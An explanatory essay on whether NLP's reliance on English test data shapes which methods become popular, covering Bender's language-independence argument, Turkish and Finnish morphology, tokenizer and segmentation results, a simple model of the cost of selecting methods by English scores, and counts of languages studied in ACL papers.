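# Anglocentrism in NLP research: does testing on English shape which methods become popular?

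## The claim about English and the terms it uses

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, such as by translating it, searching it, classifying it or answering questions about it. People use about 7,000 languages, but NLP researchers have developed most of their methods on English. Anglocentrism in NLP is the habit of treating English as the default language for building, testing and judging methods. In *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (2009), the linguist Emily Bender argued that methods chosen this way come to fit English. Later writers went further and suggested that different methods would have become popular if the field had been less centred on English.

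The first example is BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2019) trained a neural network on about 3.3 billion words of English from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the words or word pieces at random and having the network guess what was missing. After this pretraining, anyone could adapt the network to a particular task, such as telling a favourable film review from a hostile one, by training it further on a modest amount of labelled data, a step called fine-tuning. On GLUE, a public ranking of language systems, BERT scored 80.5 against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT. In their abstract, Devlin and colleagues report record results on "eleven natural language processing tasks" and do not mention English.

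GLUE consists of nine tasks, all in English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted systems that process language in a way "not exclusive to a single task, genre, or dataset", a list that does not include language. They state plainly in the body of the paper that the tasks are in English, but the benchmark's full name, General Language Understanding Evaluation, does not mention English.

In 2020 a developer named Schweter trained a BERT model from scratch on 35 gigabytes of Turkish text and released it as BERTurk. According to *TabiBERT* (Türker, Kızıloğlu and colleagues, 2025), it became the de facto standard for Turkish. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, a faster successor to BERT that can process longer texts. The paper covered only English and listed this as a major limitation. A year later Türker and colleagues trained a model of this newer design on Turkish,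 too. Their model, TabiBERT, averaged 77.28 on 27 Turkish datasets, against 75.66 for BERTurk.

So a design that won on English worked well enough in Turkish to become the standard, and its successor worked slightly better. This is evidence that methods that win on English can be useful in other languages. But every system in the Turkish comparison descends from BERT, including a larger multilingual one that beat TabiBERT with a score of 78.98, so the scores don't show whether a method designed around Turkish would have done even better.

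### How researchers choose a method

A research team usually trains several versions of a system, scores each on a development set (held-out data for choosing between versions before the final test), and keeps the best. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT for every GLUE task. They tried four learning rates, which control how much the network adjusts after each error, and kept whichever did best on the development set. Fine-tuning the larger BERT sometimes went wrong on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run on the development set.

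The final test comes next, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that everybody uses to compare methods. To enter the GLUE benchmark, a team runs its system on the test questions and uploads the answers to a website. The site computes a score for each task, averages the scores with equal weight, and lists the system on a public leaderboard. For some datasets, the organisers keep the correct answers private, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test.

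After that, other people decide whether to adopt the method. BERT's success led to smaller versions, versions for specialised domains, and Multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Benchmarks strongly influence these decisions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls them the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models and coordinating research. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes climbing leaderboards as the main way the field advances.

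English can influence each stage, and the earliest may matter most. A research team often drops a variant that scores below the alternatives on an English development set before anyone else hears of it, so nobody tries it on another language, such as Turkish.

Researchers can bring a method to a new language in two ways. One is to keep the recipe and train a new model on text in that language, as Schweter did for Turkish. The other is cross-lingual transfer, which means training a system on labelled data in one language (the source, often English) and using it in another (the target). A team might fine-tune Multilingual BERT on English film reviews and then run it on Turkish ones. A poor result could mean that the recipe suits Turkish badly, that the pretraining data included too little Turkish, or that training on English reviews prepares a model poorly for Turkish ones. Training a new model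 on Turkish rules out the third explanation and, with enough text, the second.

Advocates of machine learning have long advertised language independence, meaning that a method works about equally well across languages without being redesigned for each. Bender (2011), in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, points out that a method can be applied to a language without working well on it. Almost any learning program will run on Turkish text, for example, but only testing can show how well it works. Bender asks authors to say which languages they mean.

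### What is particular about English

Linguistic typology is the study of how, and how much, the world's languages differ in structure. Its best-known database, the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, sorts languages by features such as the usual order of subject, object and verb. Ruder (2020) reports in *Why You Should Do NLP Beyond English* that 48% of the atlas's feature categories occur only in languages with little data. Bender's 2019 essay in The Gradient lists eight properties of English that many other languages lack, including that it is spoken rather than signed. Five of the eight come up repeatedly in research on NLP methods.

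English has few forms per word. The verb *walk* has four: *walk*, *walks*, *walked* and *walking*. Turkish is morphologically rich, meaning it packs much grammatical information into word forms, so each word has many forms. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives the example *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", which breaks into *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *den* (from). Each such form is rare even in a large collection of text, so a program that treats each form as a separate item has few examples of each to learn from.

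A tokenizer cuts text into the units a language model processes. Byte pair encoding (BPE), a common tokenizer algorithm, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, it can merge *t* and *h* into *th*, then *th* and *e* into *the*. BERT uses a related algorithm, WordPiece, with 30,000 units, and splits *playing* into *play* and *ing*. Neither algorithm uses grammar. Both place cuts based on frequency, so a cut may or may not fall where a Turkish suffix begins.

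Engineers measure the result as fertility, the average number of tokens per word. On a set of Turkish exam questions, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports a fertility of 1.80 for BERTurk, 1.85 for TabiBERT, 1.94 for the multilingual model XLM-R, and 1.57 for its own tokenizer. Higher fertility means longer inputs and more computation for the same text. But fertility is only a rough guide to quality, since a tokenizer could reach a low figure by storing whole words as single tokens, which hides their suffixes.

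English also has fairly fixed word order. *The dog bit the man* and *the man bit the dog* differ in meaning only because the words are in a different order. In Turkish, *köpek adamı ısırdı* and *adamı köpek ısırdı* both mean that the dog bit the man, because the ending on *adamı* marks the man as the one bitten. A method that relies on word position therefore has more information to use in English than in Turkish.

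Written English has spaces between words, which a program can use to make a first, rough division of the text. Chinese is written without them. The sentence 我喜欢猫 ("I like cats") has four characters but three words, and many systems for Chinese, Japanese or Thai have to begin by finding the words. English also has a simple script, whose letters all belong to the small basic set that computers have handled for decades. Turkish needs only a few more letters, but even these can cause software errors. The lowercase form of the Turkish letter *I* is a dotless *ı*, so a lowercasing rule written for English turns ISI ("heat" in capitals) into *isi*, a form of the word for soot.

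The last property concerns the supply of data more than the structure of the language. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) estimates that English makes up roughly 50–60% of web content. English also has far more of the labelled datasets researchers need for training and testing. In August 2019, Bender found 961 resources for English in one catalogue, plus another 121 for American English, compared with 216 for German. Turkish was not among the languages with more than fifty.

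The effects of a language's structure and of its text supply are easy to confuse, because many of the languages that differ most from English also have the least text. Turkish helps to separate them. Schweter trained BERTurk on 4.4 billion tokens, comparable to what BERT had, so a shortage of raw text would not be a good explanation if BERTurk did badly. Newer designs are trained on far more text. ModernBERT's developers used 2 trillion tokens of English and code, while Türker and colleagues had a corpus of 87 billion tokens and went through it about a dozen times to reach 1 trillion.

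### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who say that NLP is too centred on English may mean any of the following:

1. Research concentrates on English.
2. Researchers select methods by their English scores.
3. The selected methods suit English better than they suit other languages.
4. Under another practice, other methods would have become popular.

Someone can accept the first claim, that English dominates NLP research, and reject all the rest. Counting the languages in published papers more or less settles that claim, and surveys have repeatedly found English far ahead. These counts don't show why anyone adopted a method.

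Evidence for the second claim has to come from the history of particular methods: which data the inventors tuned on, which results they advertised, and why later users said they chose the method. Devlin and colleagues tuned BERT on English data and advertised its English results, but its users may have chosen it for other reasons. Devlin and colleagues released their code and trained models for free, and reported that anyone could reproduce their fine-tuning results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. A method that is free, quick and easy to adapt might spread even if its lead on the leaderboard were small.

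Testing the third claim requires controlled comparisons of the same methods on similar data and tasks in several languages. It also requires deciding what counts as suiting English better. Suppose method A scores 90 on an English test and method B scores 88, while on a Turkish test A scores 75 and B scores 73. Both scores are lower in Turkish, perhaps because the test is harder or because the task is harder in that language (Bender herself grants that some languages are harder for some tasks), but A is still the better method. If B had scored 79 on the Turkish test, choosing by the English scores would have meant choosing the worse method for Turkish. Only such a reversal in the ranking gives a Turkish user a reason to regret the choice.

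Reversals seem to be rare in image recognition. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, models' accuracy varies considerably between datasets, but their ranking mostly stays the same, even on a dataset built to be as unlike the original as possible. If rankings were as stable across languages, English results would be a reasonable guide to which methods work best in other languages, and the second claim could be true without much harm. This is doubtful, because the same essay warns that rankings are less stable on recent benchmarks that combine many tasks, and a change of language may alter a problem in ways that a new set of photographs does not.

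Turkish tokenizers are a small test case, and the results are mixed. Altinok compared WordPiece with characters, whole words and units that follow Turkish stems and suffixes. The units based on stems and suffixes did best on grammatical tasks such as parsing, but no approach was best on every task, and Altinok recommends WordPiece with 32,000 to 52,000 units as the most dependable overall. The exact size may matter less than this range suggests, because when Altinok built the tokenizer from the largest text collection, parsing accuracy stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at every vocabulary size from 2,000 to 128,000. In an earlier study that Altinok reviews, Toraman and colleagues trained one model design with five tokenizers. WordPiece and BPE were strongest across six tasks, and a tokenizer that followed Turkish word structure was slightly behind. Erkaya and Güngör, however, got small but consistent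 gains over WordPiece by keeping suffixes whole. WordPiece, which BERT uses, therefore looks like a reasonable tokenizer for Turkish, though one that follows word structure could do better on grammatical tasks.

The fourth claim is the hardest to test, since nobody can rerun the history of the field with different benchmarks. Researchers can rank existing methods by their scores in other languages and see whether a different one comes first. They can also look for methods that did well in other languages but fell out of use after losing on English. Both approaches miss methods that teams discarded during development, as well as those nobody thought of because the problem they would solve doesn't arise in English. Even a reversal in the scores would not be enough to prove the claim, because a method that is better for Turkish could have remained unpopular for being slow or awkward to use.

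All four claims concern the language of study, meaning the language or languages whose data a paper uses. The language a paper is written in is separate, and changing it would not change the data in a benchmark such as GLUE. Blasi et al. (2022), in *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science*, describe English as the lingua franca of science. The same is true in NLP, where Türker and colleagues, for example, wrote about Turkish in English.

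The same researchers often face pressure both to publish in English and to study it, which is one reason the two get confused. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) describes scholars outside the English-speaking world who build a second dataset in English alongside their own, or establish a task in English first so that others will take it seriously. They would face this pressure to work on English even if they could publish in their own language. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) likewise describes reviewers who call a paper on another language too narrow as objecting to its "language of study".

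When a paper is written in English and about English, a reader can easily miss that it has a language of study. This is the reason for the Bender Rule, the norm that a paper should name the language it studies, even when that language is English.

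## Bender's 2009 argument that testing on English fits methods to English

The Bender Rule got its name in 2019, but Bender made the argument behind it in 2009, in a paper for a workshop in Athens on what linguistics and NLP still had to offer each other. Machine learning was replacing systems built from hand-written grammar rules, and its advocates often pointed out that it needed less work from linguists and so cost less. Bender later recalled in The Gradient that some papers also included the claim that a system was language independent because it had no specific linguistic knowledge written into it. She disputed that inference in her workshop paper.

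Bender accepts that developers can retrain a learning program on another language's data, and calls this a virtue. But she argues that a program can depend on a property of English even though nobody wrote that property into it. Developers judge their ideas by how well they work on the language they test on, so they tend to keep ideas that exploit its properties. Nobody notices the dependence until someone runs the program on a language that lacks those properties. To avoid this, developers need findings from typology, the study of how languages differ.

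Bender calls a system truly language-independent only if it "works equally well across languages". For the sake of argument, she assumes that the new language has enough annotated text, that the software can handle its script, and that everyone agrees on what counts as a word. Her argument therefore concerns the problems a system can still have with a language such as Turkish when data are plentiful.

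### Why counting word sequences suits English

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word by counting such runs in a large text. With *n* = 2, the model estimates the chance that *house* follows *my* by dividing the number of times *my house* occurs by the number of times *my* occurs. In 2009 speech recognisers and translation programs commonly used these models to choose the most plausible of several candidate sentences. Although nothing in the method refers to English, Bender argues that it works well in English partly because English has few forms per word and fairly fixed word order.

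If the sentences *I left my house*, *she left my house* and *we left my house* each occur ten times in a text, an English model counts the shared sequence *left my house* thirty times. In the Turkish equivalents, *evimden çıktım*, *evimden çıktı* and *evimden çıktık*, the verb ending shows who left, so a Turkish model counts three different word pairs ten times each.

Turkish nouns also vary in form. *Evimden* means "from my house", *evimde* "in my house" and *evime* "to my house", but a model that counts whole words treats these as no more alike than *house* and *horse*. A noun can be singular or plural, with one of six possessive endings or none, and in any of six cases. That makes 84 combinations, though a few look the same. When two such words appear next to each other, the occurrences of the pair are split among the combinations of their forms.

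A whole-word model also ignores the endings that Turkish uses where English has separate words such as *from* and *my*. In English, training on *from my house* and *from my car* provides some evidence about *from my office*. The Turkish equivalents are *evimden*, *arabamdan* and *ofisimden*. Their endings are nearly the same, but whole-word counts for the first two provide no evidence about the third.

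The effect is large in real text. In *Unsupervised segmentation of words into morphemes*, Kurimo, Creutz and colleagues report on the 2005 Morpho Challenge, a competition for programs that cut words into meaningful parts. Their Finnish collection had 40 million words of running text and 1.6 million different word forms. A list of about 410,000 forms still missed 5.5% of the words in a test text. In a speech recognition test, an n-gram model that left out the missing words got 17.9% of words wrong. Spelling those words letter by letter reduced the error rate to 10.8%, and replacing words with about 122,000 automatically discovered word pieces reduced it to 9.8%. This was an easy test, with one familiar voice reading a book, but n-gram counting did work in Finnish once the units were right. The part of the method that suited English was counting whole words.

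Free word order lowers the counts of word sequences in a different way. The Finnish sentence *koira puri miestä* means "the dog bit the man". As in Turkish, an ending marks the one bitten, so a speaker can put the three words in any of six orders to shift the emphasis. *Koira* comes directly before *puri* in only two of them. If all six orders were equally common, which they aren't, the pair *koira puri* would appear in a third of such sentences, while *dog bit* appears in nearly all of the English ones. Counting longer sequences doesn't solve this, because each order is a different three-word sequence.

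Bender qualified this point in her 2011 extension of the paper, citing the speech researcher Sanjeev Khudanpur. Word order within a phrase stays fairly stable even in languages whose phrases move around. A Finnish adjective normally stands before its noun, for instance, so the counts for *vanha koira* ("old dog") aren't split between two orders. The number of word forms therefore probably causes more of the n-gram problem than free word order does.

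### A program tested on Turkish and Finnish

Bender's second example is a program from Dasgupta and Ng's *High-Performance, Language-Independent Morphological Segmentation* (2007). It divides words into parts, for example *unfriendliness* into *un*, *friend*, *ly* and *ness*. It works from a list of words and their frequencies, without any grammar. Dasgupta and Ng tested it on English, Bengali, Finnish and Turkish, which Bender praises as a much better selection than the norm.

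The F-score measures how well such a program places its boundaries. If it gets *H* boundaries right, inserts *I* wrong ones and misses *D*, then F = 2*H* / (2*H* + *I* + *D*), usually written as a percentage. In an example from Kurimo and colleagues, a program cuts *boulevard* into *boule* and *vard*, and *cupbearers'* into *cup*, *bearer* and *s'*. The correct answer leaves *boulevard* whole and cuts *cupbearers'* into *cup*, *bear*, *er*, *s* and the apostrophe. The program gets two boundaries right, inserts one wrong one and misses two, so its F-score is 57%.

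Bender reports F-scores of 79.4 for English, 66.2 for Turkish and 66.5 for Finnish. The Finnish figure seems to be a slip, since Dasgupta and Ng give 65.2 in both their paper and their slides. English scores much higher than Finnish either way, by 12.9 points using her figure and 14.2 using theirs. Bender offers two reasons for the gap.

The first is how the program finds suffixes. If *walk* and *walking* are both on the word list, it proposes *ing* as a suffix. This requires the bare root to be on the list as a separate word. English verbs suit this method because the bare root, such as *walk*, is the form used with *I*, *you*, *we* and *they*. In Turkish, the bare root of a verb serves as a familiar command, as in *gel!* ("come!"), while other forms carry endings, as in *geldi* ("came") and *gelecek* ("will come"). For many verbs, the bare root may never appear on the list, so the program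 has nothing to compare the longer forms with.

The second reason is vowel harmony, a rule in Turkish and Finnish that changes a suffix's vowels to fit those of the root. The Turkish past tense ending is *di* in *geldi* ("came"), *dı* in *aldı* ("took"), *du* in *buldu* ("found") and *dü* in *gördü* ("saw"). Dasgupta and Ng's program allows for roots that change their spelling before a suffix, as *deny* does in *denial*, but not for suffixes that change their spelling, so it treats one Turkish ending as several unrelated ones.

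Bender introduces this explanation with the words "I speculate", and the published scores don't settle it. Dasgupta and Ng had added three techniques to a basic version of their program, including one that can recover roots missing from the word list. Together these raised the score by 6.0 points in Finnish, 3.6 in English and 2.8 in Turkish. The larger Finnish gain fits the idea that missing roots were a large part of the trouble, but the smaller Turkish gain doesn't. A direct test, which Bender didn't run, would treat the four spellings of *di* as one suffix, do the same for other endings, and measure how much of the gap remains.

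### Overfitting by researchers

A statistical model overfits when it fits the quirks of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Bender applies the term to researchers, metaphorically, as she explains in a footnote. People who develop methods rely on their intuitions about the languages they work with and on the results of testing ideas on those languages. Both influence the design, even if the finished program contains no rule about English.

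Scoring a system on held-out data, the usual check for overfitting, doesn't reveal that a method is fitted to English if the held-out data is also English, because the new text has the same few word forms and the same word order. Only testing on a language with a different structure reveals the problem. Bender therefore proposed in 2011 that a strict evaluation would hold out whole languages as well as data. Only two of the 217 conference papers she surveyed came close to doing this.

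Dasgupta and Ng's paper contains a small example of such feedback. They used word frequencies to stop their program from cutting *candidate* into *candid* and *ate*. They reasoned that a word built from a root should be rarer than the root, whereas *candidate* occurred 6,380 times in their English text and *candid* only 119 times. When they checked this rule on words divided by hand, it held for 72% of the English words and 84% of the Bengali ones. One exception was *winner*, which was more frequent than *win*. They then loosened the rule, letting a word with a suffix be up to ten times as frequent as its root, and used the same limit for all four languages. They had based the limit on English and Bengali, though nothing suggests that it was a bad one for Finnish or Turkish.

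Dasgupta and Ng extended a program by Keshava and Pitler that had won the English part of the Morpho Challenge with a score of 76.8. The same program scored only 47 on Finnish and 54 on Turkish. Dasgupta and Ng improved it considerably in both languages, but they had chosen to build on it because of its success on English.

### Are some languages simply harder?

Bender herself raises the objection that a lower score in Turkish may only mean that Turkish is harder, and she grants that difficulty sometimes does explain such a gap. For example, English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, as *though*, *tough* and *through* show, and systems that convert spelling to sound did worse on English than on German, Dutch or French. Since developers hardly neglected English, its difficulty is the natural explanation. In 2011 Bender added the example of guessing a noun's grammatical gender, which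 is harder in a language with more genders or less revealing word endings. But she argues that developers also have to look for assumptions in the system that fail in the other language, rather than assume that difficulty explains the gap.

This answer gives developers something to investigate but doesn't show what they would find. The Morpho Challenge makes it possible to test whether Turkish and Finnish words are inherently 13 points harder to divide than English ones. If they are, other good programs should show a similar gap.

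Morfessor, a program from the organisers of the competition, doesn't. It looks for a set of word pieces that gives a compact description of a whole text. A short list of pieces saves space, and so does cutting each word into few pieces, and the program seeks a balance between the two. The simplest version, Baseline, ignores where in a word a piece stands, so it cuts *swing* into *s* and *wing* because *s* is so common at the ends of words. The two later versions sort pieces into prefixes, stems and suffixes, which makes such mistakes less likely. These are the F-scores that Kurimo and colleagues report:

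| Version of Morfessor | English | Finnish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.0 | 54.2 | 51.3 |
| Categories-ML | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Categories-MAP | 66.2 | 66.4 | 70.7 |

Categories-ML does about equally well in all three languages. Creutz and Lagus report in *Morfessor in the Morpho Challenge* that the developers used English and Finnish data while building the program, but no Turkish. Turkish was therefore almost a held-out language in Bender's sense, except that the developers set one parameter separately for each language using a small sample of correct answers.

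A gap of 13 points is therefore not inherent to the languages. English may still be somewhat easier, since the best results in the competition, from a committee that took a vote among five of the programs, were 78.6 on English, 71.7 on Turkish and 68.3 on Finnish. But the higher English score could also reflect the greater effort that researchers had already put into English.

The Morfessor scores also show how an English test can mislead a developer. Moving from Baseline to Categories-MAP raised the score by 0.2 points in English, 12.2 in Finnish and 19.4 in Turkish. A team that looked only at the English scores would have had almost no reason to keep Categories-MAP, the more complicated version.

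Studies of language modelling, the task of predicting text, have found that some languages are harder to model than others, even under careful controls. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, used translations of the same text in 21 languages, so that every model had roughly the same information to predict. Languages with complex word endings were harder for both n-gram models and LSTMs, a type of neural network. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) extended the comparison to Bible translations in 62 languages. The number of different words in a language predicted difficulty, and the length of the text in characters did so to a lesser extent. *Morphology Matters* (2020) reports similar results for 50 languages, where the best predictor was the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

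The largest of these comparisons, *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), also matches the amount of text across languages. It examines 1,989 models, each trained on one of 252 languages. The way a language builds its words still helped predict performance after the researchers accounted for the amount of text and the size of the model. The effect was much weaker, but still detectable, once they also accounted for language family.

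These studies make it hard to attribute the whole gap to a shortage of text. They can't show whether the rest comes from the languages or the models, because they tested every language with the same few types of model, which researchers had developed largely on English. The Morfessor results are more informative here because one version shows a large gap and another, given the same words, shows almost none.

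### The remedy from typology

Bender asks for tests in more languages, but her main recommendation is to put linguistic knowledge into the systems. She means general facts about how languages vary, not detailed rules for each language. Typologists have already collected these facts, so using them takes little work.

Bender describes two ways to make a method work for more languages. Developers can ask which properties of English the method relies on and then remove that reliance. Her example is the factored language model, which represents each word as a bundle of features instead of an indivisible unit. Developers can also give a method adjustable settings and choose these by type of language. By her definition, a program is language independent if it first determines what type of language it has been given, perhaps by consulting a database, and then applies the settings for that type, but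 not if it has separate settings for each language on a fixed list.

This can work only if the number of types is manageable, and Bender uses the *World Atlas of Language Structures* to argue that it is. In one of its samples, 382 of 894 languages build their word forms mainly with suffixes, and the rest fall into five other classes. In another, every language has a dedicated word or affix for negation, although some need two in the same clause. Languages vary more than an English speaker might guess, but typologists have largely mapped the limits of that variation.

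Ten years later, Ponti, O'Horan and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Language Variation and Universals*, reviewed attempts to use such databases in NLP and found "consistent but modest improvements". They blame gaps and coarse categories in the databases, and developers who use only a few of the available features. They also cite Richard Sproat's more basic objection (2016) that systems that learn from data shouldn't have to commit to hand-made language types at all. Bender (2011) discusses an early attempt that used typological generalisations to help a program learn classes of words, and regrets that its developers tested it only on English.

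The modest results are evidence against Bender's remedy more than against her diagnosis. Ponti and colleagues themselves repeat her complaint that most algorithms are designed and tuned in ways that bias them towards particular languages. Morfessor may be a middle course. It uses no typological database, but its better versions include one piece of general linguistic knowledge, that words consist of prefixes, stems and suffixes, and its developers worked on Finnish as well as English.

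### What the 2011 extension changed

In the longer paper, Bender softens the definition of language independence so that a system must work equally "(or nearly equally)" well across languages, which allows for tasks that are harder in some languages than in others. She also lets authors limit the claim to a stated set, such as all languages with an established writing system, because nobody needs a claim about every conceivable language.

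Bender gave testing more prominence in later versions of the argument. In the 2009 paper, she mentioned feedback from tests only in the footnote on overfitting. In the 2011 paper, she moved this into the main text and added that success and failure on test sets from familiar languages "drives the research process". In The Gradient in 2019, she summarised the original argument as one about a "feedback loop of overfitting", in which researchers search for systems that do ever better on English test sets.

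The extension also lists dos and don'ts for authors and reviewers. Authors should name the language they study and test on languages that aren't closely related. The first of these instructions later became the Bender Rule. When a system does better in some languages than in others, authors should look for a structural reason. Bender says a small sample of languages is enough if it is diverse and isn't always the same one. Reviewers shouldn't insist that new methods be tested on the same languages as before just to make the results comparable. She thinks this habit "probably already has narrowed" the focus of the field.

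One reviewer of the paper objected that most people in the field are computer scientists with no particular interest in language independence. Bender replied that anyone who analyses language scientifically is by definition a linguist, with a linguist's responsibilities. She asked for some coursework in linguistics and more collaboration with linguists, not a second degree.

### From fitting English to becoming popular

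Bender's remark about reviewers is the closest either paper comes to a claim about which methods become popular. But saying that a field has narrowed its focus does not amount to saying that other methods would otherwise have become more popular.

In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) asked, but did not answer, whether the field would have focused on n-gram models to the same extent if English were as morphologically complex as Finnish. They also suggested that a focus on English might sustain itself because ready-made tools make it easy to try a new idea in English, while another language requires more preparation.

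In *Average Is Not Enough* (2023), Pikuliak and Šimko give the claim in its general form. They summarise Bender as arguing in 2009 that research driven mainly by evaluation in English will become biased in favour of English. This is a fair summary of the argument as Bender later told it, though it gives testing more weight than the original did. They then mention evidence that BPE and word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, do worse on morphologically rich languages, and suggest in a single sentence that in a less Anglocentric field perhaps "different methods and techniques would have become popular instead". They don't test this idea, and their own analysis is about a different problem, averaging scores over an unbalanced set of languages.

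Hovy and Spruit imagine a different English, while Pikuliak and Šimko imagine a different research practice, which the field could adopt. Neither version of the claim follows from Bender's argument alone, because a method that works worse in Turkish than in English may still be the best one available for Turkish.

### How much choosing by English scores can cost

A simple model makes the selection step exact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from real benchmarks. Suppose that researchers have *N* methods to choose from. Each has an English score and a score in another language, say Turkish, and both are standardised, so that 0 is the average method and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The two scores are jointly normal with correlation *r*. This means that the Turkish score *Y* depends on the English score *X* as follows, where *Z* is a standard normal variable independent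 of *X*:

*Y* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

Let *m*(*N*) be the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If researchers pick the method with the best English score, its expected English score is *m*(*N*). Selecting by *X* gives no information about *Z*, whose expected value stays at 0, so the method's expected Turkish score is *r* × *m*(*N*). If they had picked the method with the best Turkish score, its expected Turkish score would have been *m*(*N*).

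With ten methods, *m*(10) is about 1.54. If *r* = 0.8, choosing by English scores gives an expected Turkish score of about 1.23, compared with 1.54 for choosing by Turkish scores and 0 for choosing at random. Turkish users therefore get four fifths of the possible benefit without a Turkish test, but on average their method is worse than the one a Turkish test would have picked. Choosing by English scores would be worse for them than choosing at random, on average, only if *r* were negative.

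The expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *m*(*N*), so it grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred methods and the same correlation, it rises from 0.31 to 0.50. Losses can also add up over time, because researchers build on earlier winners. Suppose each of five rounds of improvement offers ten new variants, with as much variation as before and *r* = 0.8 throughout. Turkish scores then rise by about 6.2 in total, when they could have risen by 7.7. They rise in every round, on average, so users see steady progress and no obvious sign of the loss.

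The model covers only one of Bender's two routes. It takes the *N* methods as given, but she also argues that people's intuitions about familiar languages influence which methods they think of. If English influenced every candidate, even perfect selection on Turkish scores can only find the best of a poorly suited set.

Everything else depends on *r*, which can be roughly estimated from the Morpho Challenge. Thirteen programs have scores in all three languages, counting the three versions of Morfessor. The scores that Kurimo and colleagues report give a correlation of 0.52 between English and Finnish, and 0.45 between English and Turkish. Without one program that almost completely failed in Finnish and Turkish, these correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.73. Finnish and Turkish correlate at 0.88 even without that program, although they belong to different language families. A Finnish test would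 therefore have been a better guide than an English one for choosing a Turkish program, as Bender's emphasis on language types would suggest.

What the English winner costs speakers of Finnish and Turkish depends on which programs are in the running:

| Programs to choose from | Best on English | Its Finnish score (best available) | Its Turkish score (best available) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten competition entries | a program by Bernhard, 66.6 | 63.3 (64.7) | 55.3 (65.3) |
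| Those ten and Morfessor | Morfessor Categories-ML, 69.0 | 67.0 (67.0) | 69.2 (70.7) |
| Those thirteen and Keshava and Pitler's program | Keshava and Pitler's program, 76.8 | 47 (67.0) | 54 (70.7) |

When Morfessor is among the candidates, choosing a method by its English score loses no points in Finnish and 1.5 points in Turkish. Adding Keshava and Pitler's program to the candidates raises the loss to 20 points in Finnish and about 17 in Turkish. That program's figures are less certain than the others because its developers measured its Finnish and Turkish performance themselves on small samples.

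Correlations across all the entries can also overstate how well English scores predict scores in other languages, because a very weak program will do badly in any language. Researchers mostly choose among strong programs. Six of the thirteen programs scored above 60 on English, and among those six, English scores have a correlation of 0.57 with Finnish scores and only 0.24 with Turkish scores. Six programs, several of them versions of one another, are too few to estimate *r* reliably, but if it were as low as 0.24, choosing by English scores would give Turkish about a quarter of the benefit that choosing by Turkish scores could.

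## Counts of the languages that research papers study

Choosing methods by their English scores can harm speakers of other languages only if researchers test mostly on English. Several people have checked this by recording which languages conference papers study. They all found English well ahead, but their figures range from 47% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

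### One conference, two answers

For her 2009 workshop paper, Bender reviewed the 119 long papers from the 2008 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading conference. Of these, 95 studied a single language or a single pair of languages, such as Chinese and English in a translation system. Another 21 covered more languages, and three were formal proofs that used no language data.

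Bender counted a paper that tested a method on three languages as three studies. English accounted for 81 of the 128 single-language studies, or 63%. German and Chinese came next with five each, and Turkish had one. Related languages tend to share structure, so Bender also grouped the studies by family. Indo-European, the family that includes English, German, Russian and Hindi, made up 85% of them. The conference covered six of the 94 language families in the reference work she consulted.

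She listed studies of language pairs separately. All 41 included English, and 14 paired it with Chinese.

Bender also counted claims of language independence. Sixteen papers made the claim explicitly, and seven of these tested their systems on more than one language. The other nine based the claim on one language or one language pair. By her reading, another 13 papers made the claim implicitly.

Sabrina Mielke, who also worked on the comparisons of language models across translated texts, counted the languages at the same conference and got 87% for English. Bender explains in The Gradient that their figures differ because hers is a share of studies and Mielke's is a share of papers. For example, Joakim Nivre and Ryan McDonald's paper tested a method for parsing, or working out the structure of sentences, on 13 languages, none of them English. Mielke counted this as one paper without English,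 while Bender counted it as 13 studies without English, including the only Turkish one at the conference. Leaving the paper out would raise Bender's English share from 63% to 70%.

Translation papers widen the gap further. Bender's 63% excludes them, while Mielke seems to have counted them under both languages, since her figure for Chinese is 16% and Bender's is 4%. If Bender had included the 41 studies of language pairs and left out the parsing paper, her English share would have been 78%.

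A made-up conference with ten papers shows the effect of each counting rule. Six papers study only English, one studies translation between Chinese and English, one studies Turkish, one tests on both English and German, and one tests a parser on five other languages.

| What the counter measures | English share |
|---|---|
| Papers that study English at all | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Papers, with credit split equally among the languages in each | 7 of 10 (70%) |
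| Papers that study only English | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Single-language studies | 7 of 14 (50%) |

All of these counts are valid, but the share of papers that study only English is the most relevant to Bender's argument, because even a test on German gives authors some chance of noticing that a method depends on English.

### The counts from 2004 to 2016

In her essay, Bender presented her own counts alongside Mielke's and one by the computational linguist Robert Munro. EACL is the conference of the ACL's European chapter.

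| Conference | English | Next most common | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2004 | 87% | Chinese, 9% | Papers |
| ACL 2008 | 87% | Chinese, 16% | Papers |
| ACL 2008 | 63% | German and Chinese, 4% each | Studies |
| EACL 2009 | 55% | German, 7% | Studies |
| ACL 2012 | 86% | Chinese, 23% | Papers |
| ACL 2015 | 75% | Chinese, 5% | Papers, with split credit |
| ACL 2016 | 90% | Chinese, 13% | Papers |

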